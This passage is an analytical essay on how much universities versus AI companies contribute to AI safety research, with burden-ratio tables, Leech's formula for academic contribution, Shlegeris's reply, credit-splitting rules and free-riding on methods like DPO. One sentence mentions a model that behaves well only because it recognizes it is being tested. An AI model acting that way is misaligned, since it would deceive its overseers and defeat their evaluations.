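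- **Money.** The assumed figures are $500 million a year for AI research at the six universities and $50 billion a year for AI at the five companies. The company figure is probably low, since OpenAI alone had a compute budget of roughly $17 billion in 2025, judging by Epoch AI's figures.
- **Safety researchers.** The 2025 headcount of the field lists 71 full-time equivalents at these universities and 90 at four of the companies. It gives no figure for Microsoft.
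- **All research output.** This is each side's total number of generative AI papers, including safety papers, again with the credit divided among authors.

| Resource | Universities | Companies | Universities' share | Universities' burden ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3,000 H100s (assumed) | 5.5 million H100 equivalents | 0.05% | About 1,160 |
| Money | $500 million (assumed) | $50 billion (assumed) | 1% | 64 |
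| Safety researchers | 71 | 90 | 44% | 1.4 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 70% | 0.9 |

Universities' share of AI safety research is more than a thousand times their share of compute, slightly above their share of headcount, and a little below their share of all published research.

The compute ratio is far too high as a measure of effort, because companies use many of their chips to serve customers and train products. If only 1% of the companies' compute were available for safety research and the universities could use all of theirs, the ratio would fall to about 12. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) supports a much more cautious estimate. It finds that governments and universities together own about 15% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Even if universities had all of that, their ratio would be about 4. This is only a rough lower limit, because the calculation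 mixes six American universities with a worldwide total.

The compute ratio also rises when companies buy more chips. In *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate that computing capacity grows by about 18% a year at universities and 78% in industry. At those rates, the universities' ratio would rise by about half every year even if neither side changed how much safety research it did.

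Headcount has a different weakness. Dividing papers by safety researchers measures how much each researcher publishes, which says little about generosity. It also depends on an incomplete list. If the list missed half of the companies' safety staff, the ratio would be 2.2. If it undercounted every university group as badly as one Berkeley researcher thought it had undercounted theirs, the ratio would be about 1.1. (Dividing 63% by the universities' 22% share of the whole field would give nearly 3, but that would be a mistake, because the 22% includes nonprofits and government institutes in the total and the 63% doesn't.)

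The last row is closest to what Olson and Zeckhauser measured, since it compares safety work with everything else the same institutions could have done. Safety made up 17% of the companies' published research and 12% of the universities', so the richer side devoted a larger share to safety, as the theory predicts. But companies publish selectively, and if they were more willing to publish safety research than commercially valuable work, the 17% would be higher than safety's actual share of their research.

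Universities would look worse if their contribution were measured by citations instead of papers. They received about 40% of the citations to all the generative AI papers in the dataset, and Strauss and colleagues report that companies dominate safety citations even more. Using 40% as the contribution would lower the headcount ratio to 0.9 and leave the compute ratio above 700. The result therefore depends much more on which resource is used than on whether papers or citations are counted.

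### Counting useful work

Adding up papers assumes each one is worth about the same. This makes some sense for problems that depend on total effort, such as testing many models in many languages. But AI Impacts (2016) argued that the technical problem of making very advanced AI safe is a "single best effort" good, like deflecting an asteroid. One working solution is enough, and a hundred failed attempts may add little. Research on adversarial examples produced more than 50 published defenses that outsiders later broke, and a paper count gives each of them the same weight as randomized smoothing.

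Gavin Leech tried to allow for usefulness in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. At the time, many of them believed that only about a hundred people worked on AI safety. Leech argued that this left out academics whose research helps without being aimed at advanced AI. The model estimates the relevant share of academic AI research, SR, as

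SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI research that tries to make systems more capable.
- CS is the share of that capability research that also helps make current systems safe.
- S is the share of AI research that is directly about the safety of current systems.
- SL is the share of research on current safety that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI.

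Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives the equivalent number of relevant researchers. Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. The model then discounts this work by 80%, so a unit of it counts for a fifth as much as a unit of research aimed directly at the long-term problem.

The values used here for illustration are a field of 90,000 people, C = 0.9, CS = 0.03, S = 0.02 and SL = 0.1. Capability research contributes 90,000 × 0.9 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 243 researchers, and research on current safety contributes 90,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 180. The total is 423, or about 85 after the discount.

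For comparison, Leech knew of 37 full-time researchers among the 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for this research, since late 2018. On these numbers, academics who weren't trying to solve the problem would have contributed more than twice as much as these 37 researchers. But SL multiplies both terms, so if it is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the discounted total is only about 8. Nobody has measured SL, and changing this one guess can make the estimated academic contribution large or small.

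The formula is useful mainly because people can use it to identify which guess they disagree about. It also counts work such as DPO, which would belong in the first term as a general training method that helps with safety. It can't give a total for universities, because Leech deliberately left out academics who already worked on long-term safety. There were few of them in 2020, and there are many more now.

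### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the discount should probably be much larger. Shlegeris gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right, but thought that alignment needs "really focused attention" and that people trying to do something else will rarely solve its core problems. Shlegeris estimated that dedicated safety researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by value.

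As an illustration, if 100 dedicated researchers did 70% of the valuable work and the 423 academics did the rest, the academics would together have contributed as much as 43 dedicated researchers. That implies a discount of about 90% per academic, and the discount would be larger if there were more academics.

Shlegeris also used Leech's examples as evidence against the argument. Leech had listed nine useful academic ideas from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. The same post included two ideas from dedicated researchers in 2019 alone that seemed more important than any of the nine.

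Leech answered that the nine were only the ones that came to mind, and that a proper search would probably find many more. Leech agreed that weighting by value would be better than a simple count, and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field in a way that would allow this. Leech also suspected that the two of them disagreed about how well general AI research skills transfer to alignment. Leech later concluded that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound.

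Other commenters disagreed widely. One thought that work on a relevant topic might lose 10% of its value, or 98%, if the researcher didn't have the long-term danger in mind. Those discounts would reduce the 423 researchers to the equivalent of about 381 or 8. Another pointed out that the huge academic literature on animals doesn't mean that animal welfare gets enough attention. A third estimated that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions had very little value for understanding how models work inside.

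Shlegeris's argument is strongest for problems that ordinary research would never run into, such as a model that behaves well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. It is weaker for tools such as DPO. The Stanford team that derived DPO wanted a simpler way to train models on preferences, and safety researchers have used it ever since. Discounting all academic work by the same amount obscures this difference.

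### What academic careers reward

A university researcher who wants to work on the core problem may still have good reasons to choose another one. In the forum discussion *The role of academia in AI Safety*, the original post argues that peer review pushes people to define concrete problems and show that they have solved them. Universities also train students, and people trust their results more than blog posts. A critic replied that the need to publish leads academics to study current systems and pick easy subproblems, and that universities are too slow if the problem needs solving within ten years.

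Robustness research shows both effects. Concrete definitions made proofs possible, but they also kept researchers focused on small changes to inputs, while real attackers could make large ones.

Another participant preferred to judge each project separately, and the original poster agreed. The participant also warned that a university given money for a professorship in AI safety might spend it on research its professors would have done anyway and add "AGI safety" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) to the press release. If that happens often, grants increase the number of papers labeled as safety research more than the amount of safety research, though a grant for a specific project is easier to check.

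### Credit for funders and performers

Suppose a study costs $400,000. A foundation pays $240,000, the university contributes $80,000 in salaries, and a company contributes $80,000 in API credits and an engineer's time. The paper has five authors, four from the university and the engineer from the company. If each institution lists the paper as its own, adding up their lists counts the study three times.

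Adding up reported funding can also count the same money twice. The foundation reports a $240,000 grant, the university reports $320,000 in research spending, which includes that grant, and the company reports $80,000. The total is $640,000 for a study that cost $400,000.

The table shows three ways to divide the credit without counting anything twice.

| Rule | Foundation | University | Company |
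|---|---|---|---|
| Credit whoever paid | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Credit whoever did the work, by number of authors | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Give half the credit for paying and half for the work | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Crediting the funder is useful for showing who gave something up, while crediting the performer is useful for showing where the skills are and which institutions' closure would hurt the field. The third rule gives each side exactly half the credit without justification, and the result shows neither of these things clearly. It is better to publish the figures from both of the first two rules.

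The same rule should apply to both the contribution and the resources. If the university gets 80% of the credit for doing the work, but only its own $80,000 counts as its resources, its burden ratio for this study is 4. If the grant also counts, as money the university could spend, the ratio falls to 1. Leaving grants out of the denominator can therefore make a university look very generous.

Strauss and colleagues credit only authors, so foundations and governments get no credit. They found surprisingly little joint authorship between the universities and companies they studied, which suggests that double counting of authors is a fairly small problem in their data. Ignoring funding is probably a bigger problem. For example, a university paper from an Alignment Project grant could count as purely academic even though OpenAI had paid for part of it.

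Deciding who made the study possible is harder. If the foundation had many equally good applicants, it could have funded another group instead, and money was the scarce resource. If only this group had the skills, the money would have achieved little without it. The Alignment Project rejected more than 90% of its applicants, which suggests that money is often scarce, though the published figures don't show how many of the rejected proposals were good.

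### Choosing to contribute, or being paid to

Unlike the countries in the alliance model, a university group usually spends somebody else's money. The group's high output may therefore have the same explanation as Norway's large payments for NATO pipelines, because a small member can afford to do much more when others cover most of the cost of each addition. Researchers also benefit privately, as Portugal did, because safety papers help them get jobs, promotions and more grants. The research is still as useful under these explanations, but it is weaker evidence of generosity.

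Grants still leave academics some choice. Most professors who study AI safety could have studied something else, and many could earn far more at a company. When an academic earning $113,000 turns down a $335,000 job to do independent safety research, the $222,000 difference is a contribution that appears in no budget. Counting all of it would overstate the contribution, however, because people also stay at universities for the freedom, the teaching or the job security.

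Researchers, more than their universities, decide whether university resources go to safety. When a university provides a building and a salary for a computer science professor, it is funding research in general, and the professor chooses to work on safety. The university makes a deliberate contribution when it uses its own money to hire safety researchers or buy them GPUs. Counting papers does not distinguish between these two cases.

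### Companies' use of academic research

Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO and owed Stanford nothing for the method, and Anthropic used Cybench for more than a year. Governments want companies to use publicly funded research, even though this resembles free-riding. Governments fund it largely because private companies would do too little of it themselves, and a safety method that no developer adopted would waste public money.

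Blomquist and colleagues describe free-riding more narrowly, as investing too little in safety because others' investments will provide the benefit. They say companies, countries and research institutions might all do this. By this definition, Meta would be free-riding if it had cut its own safety research because it expected Stanford to do the work. Meta's adoption of DPO doesn't show that it did, since showing this would require knowing what Meta would have spent on safety research if the academic result hadn't existed.

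Universities also get a great deal from companies for free. The Stanford team tested DPO on conversations that Anthropic had published, and many academic experiments depend on open-weight models that cost companies millions of dollars to train. A company that uses academic methods and benchmarks gives back much less if it keeps its own safety findings secret than if it publishes weights, data and methods, though its customers and the public may still benefit from a safer product.

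The complaint about free-riding is most convincing for the upkeep of benchmarks. Someone has to replace a benchmark once the best models have solved it, and academics get little credit for maintaining old work. The companies that rely on these benchmarks could easily afford to pay for new ones, but each would prefer that somebody else did.
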